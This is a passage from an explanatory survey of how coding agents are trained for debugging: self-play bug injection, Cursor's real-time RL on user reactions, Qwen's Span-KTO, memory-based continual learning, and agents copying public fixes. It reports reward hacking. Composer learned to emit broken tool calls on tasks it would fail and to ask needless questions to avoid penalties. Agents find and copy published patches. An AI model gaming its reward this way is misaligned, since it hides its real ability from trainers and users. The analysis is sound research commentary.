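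Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, found one reason why self-play can be slow. They examined 63 self-made bugs, with four repair attempts on each. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three, so GRPO could learn nothing from 79.4% of the bugs. Such uniform results are more likely with four attempts than with eight. If the solver repairs a bug a quarter of the time, the chance that some attempts succeed and others fail is 68% with four attempts and 90% with eight. Still, many of the bugs were probably too hard for the solver however many attempts it had.

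To address this, they use a stronger model as a teacher, which solved 17 of the 47 bugs at least once. The student first imitates the teacher's reliable repairs, then trains by reinforcement learning on bugs that it now solves sometimes but the teacher solves more often. After two rounds, the student scored 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 29.1% for their version of SSR and 30.8% for a model trained only to imitate the teacher on more than 6,500 SWE-smith tasks. The advantage over imitation alone was small on this benchmark but larger on command-line tasks outside the training data, where the student scored 17.2% and the imitation-only model scored 9.8%.

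*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver's failures more directly. A language model reads the solver's past attempts and writes notes on what the solver tends to get wrong, and the injector uses these notes to choose new bugs. In OAuthLib, a Python library for logins, the solver often confused values that are all stored as text but mean different things, such as a timestamp and a one-time code, so the notes suggest bugs that swap them. After three rounds, the solver fixed 50.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 47.0% for SSR. Without the notes, it fixed 46.2%.

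Xiao and colleagues also found a more useful reward for the injector than the solve rate. They calculate how training on each new bug would change the model and compare this with the change that would improve its results on 100 trusted tasks. The more closely the two changes align, the higher the reward. Rewarding difficulty alone gave a final score of 47.4%, rewarding bugs that the solver repairs about half the time gave up to 48.8%, and this method gave 50.4%. The differences are close to the usual noise on this benchmark, but they fit the finding in SSR that the solve rate is a poor guide to whether a bug is worth learning from. The method requires a set of trusted tasks, which SSR was designed to do without. Its gains also slowed, reaching 52.0% by the fifth round, while SSR levelled off at 48.0%. The team attributes this to the fixed set of codebases, from which there was little new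 left to learn.

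## Cursor and Qwen: learning from developers' reactions

Self-play can supply new bugs, but its reward still comes from tests that run before any developer sees the patch. Reward could also come from whether developers keep the patch, undo it or tell the agent that it is still wrong. Their requests also bring in code that no fixed training set contains.

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on customers' reactions as they arrive. The Qwen Team used stored conversations between a coding assistant and Alibaba's own engineers. Debugging is only part of the work in both cases, and neither company reports separate debugging results from live use.

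### The reward for an accepted suggestion

Cursor first tried the method on Tab, an autocomplete model that predicts a developer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the developer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

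$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on any further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, developers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and mainly saw fewer unwanted ones. Making no suggestion is often the right choice for an autocomplete model, but a similar incentive later caused problems in Composer.

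### A new model every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor was using a similar approach for Composer, a model that works as an agent. The company puts a version of the model, called a checkpoint, into its editor and records how developers respond. It collects billions of tokens from these sessions, converts the responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint on a set of evaluations, including CursorBench, a private benchmark built from its engineers' coding sessions, and releases it to customers if the scores do not drop significantly. The cycle takes about five hours.

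The main attraction of learning from developers' reactions is that nobody has to simulate the developer. A container can reproduce a codebase and its tools quite faithfully, but a person who gives vague instructions, interrupts and changes their mind is much harder to reproduce. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instead builds profiles of users from SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, and has a language model play those users. The model in training writes only the final reply in each simulated conversation. Unlike Cursor's method, this doesn't expose customers to untested checkpoints, but any mistake in the simulated users becomes part of the training.

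The speed matters because the data should come from the model that Cursor is updating. Suppose a checkpoint adds long comments to 40% of its edits, and developers dislike most of them. One update cuts the share to 5%, which is about right. If Cursor trained on the old sessions again, the complaints in them would push the share down further, even where comments help. The old sessions would also contain no reactions to any new mistakes the updated model makes. The formula for the update averages over the current policy's actions, so a sample from an earlier policy gives a biased estimate.

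Training can tolerate some delay, but very stale samples make learning worse. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes methods that update the model while an attempt is still running, so that a single trajectory contains output from old and new versions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same technique for training in simulated environments, where the team also tries to keep samples close to the current model. Five hours is therefore not a strict limit. Jackson and colleagues had more reason to avoid another source of error because live reactions are noisy and need large batches to show any progress.

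### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

An A/B test with randomly assigned users is better evidence than a month-to-month comparison, because both groups work during the same period. However, Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error, and they don't say whether the percentages are relative changes. If 80% of edits stayed before, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise that to 81.8%.

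The test also doesn't show that more of the code was correct. Developers may keep a faulty edit because they haven't noticed the fault, and the share of edits they keep would also rise if the agent stopped attempting difficult ones. Dissatisfied messages might have fallen partly because the agent was faster. Cursor trains on reactions much like these, so the first two measures are probably close to the reward itself. Improvement on them shows that the training achieved its immediate aim, but an independent check, such as the rate of bugs found later, would be a better measure of the quality of the repairs.

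### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer needs valid tool calls to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call, so those attempts never received a negative reward. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The model could probably learn this without training on the broken calls because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose that on one kind of difficult bug, 95% of attempts use valid calls and mostly fail, while 5% contain a broken call. The bad rewards make valid calls less likely, so broken calls, which are excluded from training, take up a growing share. On easy bugs, valid calls earn good rewards and broken ones become rarer. The policy ends up breaking its calls mainly on tasks it would have failed. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as negative.

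The second hack was harder to recognize because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it could not be penalized there for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. For example, an agent asked to fix the invoice bug could ask whether a partly filled page should count as a page, even though the user's report already makes that clear.

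Tab's simplified reward shows how this can happen. If an accepted edit scores 0.75, a rejected edit scores −0.25 and a question scores 0, asking is better whenever the edit has less than a 25% chance of acceptance. A 0.1 penalty for an unnecessary question would lower that threshold to 15%. Composer's actual reward was different, and Jackson and colleagues do not publish it. They say only that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed. Without a change to the reward, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilized.

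Simply penalizing questions would create the opposite problem, an agent that guesses when it should ask. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes separate evaluations of when an agent should seek clarification and when it should trust a user who has already confirmed a decision. Users differ in how often they want an agent to ask questions.

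### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward formula can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will object, whereas in a simulated environment a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

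If that condition held, there would be no reward hacking, but it failed in both of Cursor's own examples. The broken calls may have annoyed users, but Cursor's filter removed those sessions before the users' reactions could count. Cursor discovered the problem with clarifying questions by tracking how often the model edited code, and it doesn't credit user complaints with the discovery. This kind of monitoring also works in simulated environments, as it did for Composer 2.5.

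Users can also be satisfied with code that is wrong. In one example from the labelling instructions in *The Verification Horizon*, a developer approves a recursive function after looking only at its name and inputs. The function has no stopping condition, so it would keep calling itself until the program crashed. The Qwen Team labels the reaction as positive but warns against using the code as a good example.

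In debugging, this can happen even when the developer tests the repair. The user with 101 invoices could try the patch `if n == 101: return 3`, see the missing invoice appear and thank the agent. Cursor's argument is strongest for failures that a user notices immediately, such as a slow response, a needless question or an edit to the wrong file, and much weaker for a patch that removes the symptom but leaves the bug. Such a patch can also pass a loose test suite.

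### How Qwen labels a reply

The Qwen Team's data came from senior software engineers at Alibaba who used a coding assistant in their daily work. It contains 125,528 trajectories (whole conversations) with 535,737 rounds, each consisting of one user message and the assistant's full response. Half of the conversations ended within three rounds, and 90% within eight.

Engineers rarely rate a response, so the team had a Qwen model infer a rating from the engineer's next message. The model labels each reply as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous response, cites words from the reply as evidence, and chooses neutral when in doubt. Pasting an error message is negative if the error came from running the assistant's code, but neutral if the assistant had asked for the message to diagnose a fault. Moving on to the next task is also neutral, while building on a specific part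 of the assistant's answer is positive.

A separate label records whether the reaction was fair. For example, if an engineer blamed the assistant for failing to read a file that another program had locked, the judge would mark the engineer's reply as negative but unreasonable.

Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People tend to speak up when something is broken and carry on when it works. The negative replies were also clearer: 81.8% of the judge's negative labels were high-confidence, compared with only 18.7% of its neutral ones. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about faulty execution, such as code that crashed, 21.1% were about misunderstood requests, and 6.3% were about work that went beyond the request.

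The judge found 98.9% of reactions reasonable. It marked 60.8% of rounds as negative in conversations it classed as failures, compared with 7.6% in those it classed as successes. The team takes this agreement as a sign that the labels are reliable, but it is weak evidence because one model assigned both sets of labels from the same text. Before labelling, the team removed lengthy tool output and reduced tool calls to summaries, so the judge could recognize an angry reply much more easily than a bug the engineer had missed.

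### Training away from a rejected response

The team compared three ways of training on these conversations. The first was plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate every assistant response, including those engineers rejected. The second also trains on every response, but gives a weight of 1.2 to those that drew approval, 1.0 to neutral ones and 0.8 to rejected ones, so rejected responses still become more likely, but by less.

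The third method, Span-KTO, can make a rejected response less likely. It adapts Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same request. A span is everything the assistant wrote in response to one request. For span $k$, training compares the current model $\pi$ with a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

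$$r_k = \sum_{t \in k} \left[\ln \pi(y_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\right]$$

where $y_t$ is a token in the span and each probability depends on the text before it. If $r_k$ is positive, the model has become more likely to write that response. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} -\sigma(\beta(r_k - z)) & \text{if the user approved} \\ -\sigma(-\beta(r_k - z)) & \text{if the user objected} \end{cases}$$

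Here $z$ is a running average of $r_k$ over recent spans, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. The formula leaves out a weight for each of the two cases. Neutral responses have no preference term, and the model imitates them.

Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to fix the invoice program's page count, and it rewrites the whole export module. The engineer tells it to undo that and change only the calculation. The assistant does so, and the engineer says the fix works. The rewrite is a negative span, and the one-line change is a positive one.

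At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $r_k$ is 0 for both spans. If $z$ is also 0, each loss is −0.5. Suppose training then lowers $r_k$ to −40 for the rewrite and raises it to +40 for the small change, while $z$ stays at 0. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value that worked best, both losses fall to −σ(0.4) = −0.60. For a rewrite of 400 tokens, an $r_k$ of −40 means each token is about 10% less likely than before. The loss curve flattens as $r_k$ moves away from $z$. At a distance of 500, its slope is less than 3% of its initial value, so a single response can't keep moving the model in one direction.

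The label covers the whole response, including any useful searches and commands that came before the mistake. It is more specific than one reward for an entire conversation, but it doesn't show which step was wrong. Cursor tries to identify that step with targeted hints for Composer 2.5.

### Gains over imitation

These are average scores over SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual:

| Method | Setting | Average score |
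|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Every response weighted equally | 41.8% |
| Weighted imitation | Rejected responses weighted 0 | 37.2% |
| Weighted imitation | Rejected responses weighted 0.5 | 35.1% |
| Weighted imitation | Rejected responses weighted 0.8 | 44.4% |
| Span-KTO | $\beta$ = 0.005 | 45.5% |
| Span-KTO | $\beta$ = 0.01 | 47.8% |
| Span-KTO | $\beta$ = 0.02 | 43.8% |

Ignoring the rejected responses made the model worse, probably because they contain a lot of competent work alongside the mistake. Span-KTO beat plain imitation at all three settings, but at $\beta = 0.02$ it did slightly worse than the best weighted version. The team reports the best checkpoint of each method and appears to have chosen $\beta$ using these same benchmarks, so the best score is probably somewhat too high.

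On SWE-bench Verified, Span-KTO scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation. The largest gain, from 14.8% to 28.1%, was on Aone-bench, an internal set of software tasks. The smallest gain over weighted imitation, from 67.0% to 67.4%, was on OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions built into its harness.

The training also changed how the agent behaved on tasks it failed to solve. Another model graded its trajectories on the six kinds of fault the team had used to classify complaints. On unsolved tasks, the efficiency score rose by 34.5% and the communication score by 26.5%, as the agent made fewer pointless retries and explained problems more clearly. On solved tasks, no score rose by more than 6.8%. These changes would help a developer who has to take over a failed repair, but a pass-or-fail reward would not encourage them.

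These results support using complaints as well as successes, but they don't show that developers' reactions are a better reward than tests. All three methods trained on the same conversations, and none used a test-based reward. Unlike Cursor's method, Span-KTO learns from stored responses and never has the current model generate new ones, so its data gets staler as training proceeds. The Qwen Team describes current uses of developer feedback as largely passive and offline, and proposes online learning as a next step.

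### Reactions that come too late

Some of the most informative reactions come long after the conversation. A colleague may revert the patch a week later, the same ticket may come back after a month, or the patch may bring down a service. None of the systems examined here trains on these outcomes as rewards. At Alibaba, an engineer's request to undo a change counts as a negative reply only if it comes in the same conversation. Cursor checks whether edits stay in the codebase, but when it published its post, it usually received its feedback within an hour.

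*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a related method from Tencent Cloud, trains an autocomplete model on the code that developers finally leave in place of its suggestions. The model therefore learns from the developer's correction as well as from whether the suggestion was accepted. This training raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%. *Echo* stops tracking the code even earlier, recording the final version when the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding lines. The paper calls this code verified, but if a bug in it appears the next day, the bug is already part of the training target.

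Late outcomes are hard to use in a five-hour training cycle. If a ticket is reopened after 30 days, Cursor could have released 144 newer checkpoints. In theory, a trainer can correct for this by weighting each old trajectory by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the model that generated it. But small differences multiply over a long attempt. If the probability of each token has risen by just 1%, the weight for 1,000 tokens is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000, and a few trajectories would dominate the update.

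It's also hard to tell which patch caused a late failure. A revert is the easiest case because the project's history usually records the reverted change, although developers also revert good code when plans change. A returning ticket may describe a different fault with the same symptom. A production incident may depend on several changes by different people and on a sudden increase in traffic.

The absence of a complaint is ambiguous too. Suppose that 20 of 100 patches are wrong, and five of those lead to a new ticket within a month. The other 95 look successful, but 15 of them, or 16%, are wrong, and the special case for 101 invoices could easily be one of those 15.

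One way around the delay is to train a model to predict late outcomes and use its predictions as immediate rewards. ZenML, a machine-learning software company, summarizes a discussion in which Cursor's team considered reward models with access to what the user did after receiving a suggestion. The team thought the policy might need much more training before it learned to exploit these models. The Qwen Team is more doubtful about learned reward models, for the same reason it distrusts any fixed reward. Regularly retraining the reward model on new outcomes could help, but each correction would have to wait for those outcomes.

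For now, late outcomes are easier to use outside the reward. Cursor's team also discussed whether customers switch models or leave Cursor, which could help the company choose between checkpoints. Robinson described evaluations based on real incidents, in which the agent gets the logs, chat messages and documents that the engineers had and must reach the same diagnosis. One CursorBench task gives the agent a short complaint that an operation reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. A fault in a build tool causes this by leaving an old error in memory between attempts. Once the cause of an incident is known, the incident can become a repair task for any later model, so the delay no longer matters.

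Cursor expects feedback from developers to become less frequent but clearer. As agents take on longer tasks in the background, developers may return only every few hours, but they will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues are adapting their training to this change.

### Private code as training data

Live training uses trajectories that contain customers' code and instructions, and Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organizations. Linking a patch to later tickets and incidents would require Cursor to keep more of this material for longer.

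The ownership of the data has changed since Cursor described its method. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build. Four days after the purchase, *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor had switched on its new code-hosting service by default for paid plans without publishing data terms for it. A hosting service holds the record of later changes and reverts needed to compute delayed rewards, but this doesn't mean that Cursor trains on it.

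The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a more specific concern, which Cursor's engineers identified in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent they were developing while the purchase was still under way. An investigation alone doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX or that Composer's real-time training was involved.

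## Recurring bugs in a changing repository

Cursor retrains Composer every few hours, but training on new bugs can weaken what a model learned from old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is one reason an agent may have to diagnose the same failure again. Another is that the code keeps changing, so a lesson can become wrong even if the agent retains it.

Suppose last year's bugs in the invoicing program were mostly lost remainders, and an agent trained on them repairs 60% of them. This month, nearly all the bugs involve time zones. After an update on this month's bugs, the agent's repair rate rises from 20% to 50% on time-zone bugs but falls from 60% to 45% on lost remainders. The update made the agent more likely to start in the date-handling code and therefore less likely to start at a division, and the new batch contained no lost remainders to counteract this.

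Data that changes like this over time is called non-stationary. Both the mix of bugs and the right answer can change. If a developer moves the page calculation from `pages.py` to `layout.py`, the agent should stop opening `pages.py` first but keep checking for a remainder.

Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025), in *SWE-Bench-CL*, define forgetting as the average drop from an agent's best earlier result on each old task to its final result:

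$$F = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left(\max_k a_{k,j} - a_{N,j}\right)$$

Here $a_{k,j}$ is the success rate on task $j$ after the agent has learned from task $k$, and $N$ is the number of tasks. For lost remainders, the drop is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. The formula counts every drop as a loss, even if the agent has only unlearned an outdated file location.

### Protecting old skills during training

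Nouwou Mindom, Da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Continuously Learning Bug Locations*, tried to limit forgetting in a narrower task than repair. Their agent received a bug report and ranked a project's files by how relevant they were to the bug. A search engine first picked the 31 files whose text best matched the report. The agent then moved them into a ranked list one at a time, and reinforcement learning trained it to choose the relevant ones early. Its reward at step $t$ was

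$$r_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{3 \times \text{relevance}}{\log_2(t+1) \times d} & \text{for a new file} \\ -\log_2(t+1) & \text{for a file already in the list} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the average distance between relevant files in the list. If $d$ is 1, a relevant file earns 3 at the first step and 1 at the seventh.

The team compared two existing ways to prevent forgetting. CLEAR stores old attempts and mixes them with new ones during training. It reweights the old attempts to correct for their age, with a cap on each weight. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no attempts. It makes changes to important weights costly by adding a penalty to the loss:

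$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, I_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $I_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss if $I_i = 10$, but only 0.0005 if $I_i = 0.1$.

The data came from seven open-source Java projects, each with 20 to 6,495 bug reports. The agent trained on the earliest 60% of reports and was tested on the rest. During training, it alternated between the files recorded when developers fixed the bug and the versions that existed between the report and the fix. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can handle files that change while a bug is open, but not whether training on newer bugs makes it worse at older ones.

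An earlier system, FLIM, did perform worse on changing files. On the Tomcat project, it ranked a relevant file first for 47% of reports when it used the files from the time of the fix, and for none when it used the changing versions. CLEAR scored 5% on both, but a score that low had little room to fall. The paper reports improvements of up to 83% in how often a relevant file comes first, but on the changing files the new agents ranked one first for only 2% to 17% of reports, depending on the project and method. Randomly ordering 31 files, one of them relevant, would put the relevant file first 3% of the time.

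A third system, FBL-BERT, put a relevant file first more often than the new agents on all five projects where the team compared them. On SWT, its best versions scored 53%, compared with 8% for CLEAR. The paper reports that the new agents did better when the top five or ten files counted, but this comparison is doubtful because FBL-BERT's score on SWT falls from 53% for the top file to 17% for the top five. The share of reports with at least one relevant file can't fall as the list gets longer, so these scores probably measure the share of listed files that are relevant.

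The clearest advantage was shorter training time. CLEAR took 19 to 43 minutes to train on each of the five larger projects, while RLocator, an earlier reinforcement-learning system, took 8.5 to 13.6 hours.

The team also added a reward bonus for files that a simple statistical model predicted were likely to contain bugs, based on recent changes and earlier bug fixes. This reduced the forgetting score from between 3 and 6 to about 1 or less. Some of the reduction may be arithmetic, because the score divides the drop in reward by the highest reward the agent achieved, and a bonus at every step raises the highest reward even if the drop stays the same. The team didn't report forgetting for an agent without CLEAR or EWC, so the results don't show how much forgetting either method prevented.

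### Keeping lessons as text

An agent can also record its lessons in writing instead of updating the model's weights. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Continuous Learners*, built EvoCoder to apply this approach to writing scripts that reproduce reported bugs. They began with 84 faulty scripts from an earlier system, CodeR. Some mistakes appeared across projects, such as printing the expected error message instead of triggering the error. Others recurred within one project. For example, three Django scripts failed because each tried to load a module that did not exist.

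After each attempt, a second model reads the trajectory and the developers' test for the bug and writes lessons in two lists, one for all repositories and one for the current repository. It then compares them with the stored lessons and can add, edit, merge, remove or endorse entries. A lesson starts with an importance of 2 and gains 1 with each endorsement. Up to ten lessons go into the prompt for the next bug. In one case, a lesson about the testing tool pytest led the agent to run its script with the `pytest` command instead of plain Python, and the script then reproduced the bug.

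Human judges accepted 53.3% of EvoCoder's scripts on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 45.0% for LIBRO, the best earlier system, and 33.3% for CodeR. EvoCoder's rate fell to 46.3% without the repository-specific lessons and to 49.0% without the general ones. Those two results differ by only eight tasks, too few to show which kind of lesson matters more. When Lin and colleagues gave the scripts to two repair systems, one fixed 18 of 68 bugs, up from 15, and the other fixed 18, up from 16.

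The lessons also depend on the developers' tests, which usually exist only after someone has fixed the bug. Relying on these tests is practical where people still review and merge every repair, but an agent working alone would have to judge its own attempts. A related weakness is that EvoCoder's importance score rises when the second model agrees with a lesson, even if the lesson hasn't helped with any later bug.

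### Learning which notes to use

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, apply reinforcement learning to the choice of notes. Each entry in the memory contains a description of a past task, a record of what the agent learned from it, and a number $Q$ that estimates how useful the entry is. For a new task, the program finds entries with similar descriptions and ranks them by

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{similarity} + \lambda \times Q$$

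after putting similarity and $Q$ on a common scale. The best entries go into the model's prompt. After the attempt earns a reward $r$, the program updates each entry it used:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose a user reports that the last row of thumbnails is missing. One note gives the location of the thumbnail code and is very similar to the report, but attempts that used it mostly failed. Another note recommends checking for a lost remainder. It is less similar to the report, but attempts that used it often succeeded. If the location note has a scaled similarity of 1 and a scaled $Q$ value of −1, and the remainder note has a scaled similarity of 0 and a scaled $Q$ value of 1, then with $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best, the location note scores 0 and the remainder note scores 0.5.

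The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how quickly a bad note loses its influence. Suppose a note has a $Q$ of 0.9 when a code rewrite makes it wrong, and every later attempt that uses it gets a reward of 0. With $\alpha = 0.2$, its $Q$ falls to 0.72, 0.58 and then 0.46 over three failures, which take at least a year if similar bugs appear only twice a year. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one failure lowers it to 0.45, but a single unlucky attempt would do the same to a good note. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average $Q$ settles at the note's true usefulness, but the proof assumes a fixed mix of tasks, and the mix changes in a live repository.

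They tested MemRL on short programming problems and operating-system tasks, among others, but not on bugs in whole repositories. These are the success rates with and without memory:

| Method | Programming, repeated tasks | Programming, new tasks | System tasks, repeated | System tasks, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 48.5% | 48.5% | 67.4% | 67.3% |
| Notes chosen by similarity | 47.5% | 47.9% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
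| MemP, an earlier memory system | 57.8% | 49.4% | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| MemRL | 59.5% | 50.8% | 78.8% | 74.6% |

The agent went through the repeated tasks ten times, and the table shows its success rate on the last pass. For new tasks, its memory was frozen after training. In programming, MemRL gained 11 points on problems it had seen but only 2.3 on new ones. This is encouraging for bugs that return almost unchanged, but much less so for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the code. Part of the gain on repeated tasks comes from having more tries. Given ten attempts without memory, the model solved 57.7% of the programming problems at least once, compared with 62.7% for MemRL over its ten passes.

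A note can also get a high $Q$ value because it happens to be used with easy bugs, even if the model would have repaired them without it. GRPO largely avoids this problem by comparing attempts at the same task, but MemRL's update has no such comparison. When several notes go into one prompt, they all get the same reward whether or not each one helped, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

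### From one bug to the next in the same project

*SWE-Bench-CL* turns 273 tasks from SWE-bench Verified into eight sequences, one per Python project. Joshi and colleagues order the tasks by date and then by difficulty, so an agent may get a later, easier bug before an earlier, harder one. Their trial of an agent with memory was inconclusive. Pass rates were generally below 8.5%, and memory made little difference or slightly reduced them. But the testing software often failed on these tasks, so the memory probably filled up with failed attempts.

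Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, provide better evidence, though from only 19 real bugs. An agent repairs nine in the Python library tablib and then ten in another, tenacity. A successful repair earns

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{steps} - 1}{40}$$

and a failure earns 0. An agent that learns where the main code is and how to run the tests might therefore cut a repair from ten steps to five, which would raise its reward from 0.775 to 0.9. To separate learning from ability, the team runs each system with and without its past experience and compares the rewards.

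The system that did best across the benchmark's six kinds of task simply kept its full history in Claude Sonnet 4.6's input. With experience, it achieved 25.4% of the improvement that was possible over its score without experience. But it gained very little on the bug repairs, where the reward curves with and without experience overlapped. The other tasks included poker and sales forecasts, so the overall result is weak evidence about debugging.

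More elaborate memory systems did not do better overall. When Sonnet kept notes instead of its full history, its gain fell to 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically, gained 20.2%, compared with 20.1% for the full history, and cost about the same. Another system, ACE, gained 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run, more than three times as much as the full history. Asawa and colleagues found that stored experience often made the agents perform worse, because they generalized from too little evidence or kept relying on information that was out of date. Keeping the full history works for a few dozen tasks, but the history of a project with thousands of bugs would not fit in the model's input.

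Both benchmarks start each task from the project's own code, so an agent never works on code that contains its earlier repairs. *ChainSWE* (2026) has agents fix a chain of related bugs without resetting the code between them, and grades each repair as well as the whole chain. If an agent fixes the invoice count with a special case for 101 invoices, the special case is still in the code when the next bug report arrives.

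None of these studies reports how often real bugs recur, whether as the same fault returning or as the same kind of mistake in a new place. That rate largely determines whether these methods are worthwhile, since a note about a bug that never returns only takes up space. *SWE-Bench-CL* offers some indirect evidence. In 100 of its 273 tasks, the reference fix changes at least one file that another task's fix also changes, though the share varies from 13% in scikit-learn to 59% in xarray. The fixes have little text in common, with an average similarity of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers therefore often return to the same files, but usually to make a different change. Low similarity doesn't rule out recurring mistakes, because two bugs in different files can both drop a remainder and have fixes that share almost no text.

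EvoCoder's lessons mostly concern mistakes that the agent itself repeats across unrelated bugs, which is another kind of recurrence. Setting up Django incorrectly can spoil an attempt to fix any Django bug, so a lesson about setup can be useful much more often than a lesson about one bug.

### Weights or notes

| | Training the model's weights | Storing notes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High before use, with no extra text to read afterwards | Low before use, but the model reads extra text on every task |
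| Speed | Usually needs many attempts | Available for the next task |
| Forgetting | New training can weaken unrelated skills | Old notes remain, but the program may not retrieve them |
| Reversal | Restoring an earlier version also loses later improvements | Someone can delete or edit a single note |
| Harm from a wrong lesson | Can affect any task and is hard to trace | Mostly affects tasks that retrieve the note, and people can read it |

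None of these studies tested both approaches on the same bugs. Zhang and colleagues argue that training takes a lot of compute and causes forgetting, but they compared MemRL only with other methods that don't update the weights. Asawa and colleagues didn't test weight updates either. The comparison therefore rests mainly on how the two approaches work.

An agent that uses notes can still forget how to solve a task. Zhang and colleagues counted tasks that their agent had solved on an earlier pass but later failed. These made up 4.1% of its failures on an average pass, and 7.3% without the filters that exclude weakly related notes. The model didn't change, so the forgetting came from changes in which notes it received.

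Irrelevant notes can also influence a repair. Joshi and colleagues placed an unrelated bug and its fix before a new task in the prompt and compared the model's answer with its answer without them. The average difference was about 0.45, on a scale where 0 means the same content. The score measures how much the answers changed, not whether they got worse, and two answers to an identical prompt might also have differed somewhat. Still, a program that retrieves past fixes, as LinkedIn's does, needs to be able to return nothing when none is relevant.

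Notes seem better suited to facts about one repository, such as where the page calculation is or which command runs the tests. These facts can change suddenly, and correcting a note is much easier than retraining a model. Training is better suited to habits that stay useful when the code changes, such as checking what happens to a remainder, because the model can use a trained habit without retrieving the right note.

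## Agents that look up the fix: Poolside, Qwen and MiMo

Memory systems look up old fixes on purpose, but doing this in training causes trouble, because the bug in the task is itself an old one and the developers' fix is usually public. If an agent finds this fix and copies it, the patch is correct and passes every test, including one with 151 invoices that would catch a special case for 101. Better tests can't detect the copying, because a copied repair may be the same code as one the agent worked out itself.

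An agent may be able to find the fix in several places. The builder of a task returns the code to its state before the fix, but the project's version history may still contain the fix and later changes. The fix may also be on the web, in the project's public repository, a newer release or an archive. Test files can reveal it too, as can anything the builder's tools left on the disk.

A synthetic task with no published fix can still leak part of its answer. Composer 2.5, for example, recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache. The signature gave only the function's name, inputs and outputs, so the model still had to write the rest. To prevent such leaks, the task's builder has to find every trace of the deleted code that other programs kept.

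GRPO reinforces copying a fix most strongly on bugs that the agent rarely repairs itself. If all eight attempts at a hard bug fail, the policy learns nothing from them. But if the agent finds and copies the developers' patch in one attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the seven failed attempts to repair the code get −0.38 each. The main thing the policy can learn from this bug is then to search for the patch.

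### A 20% jump over a weekend

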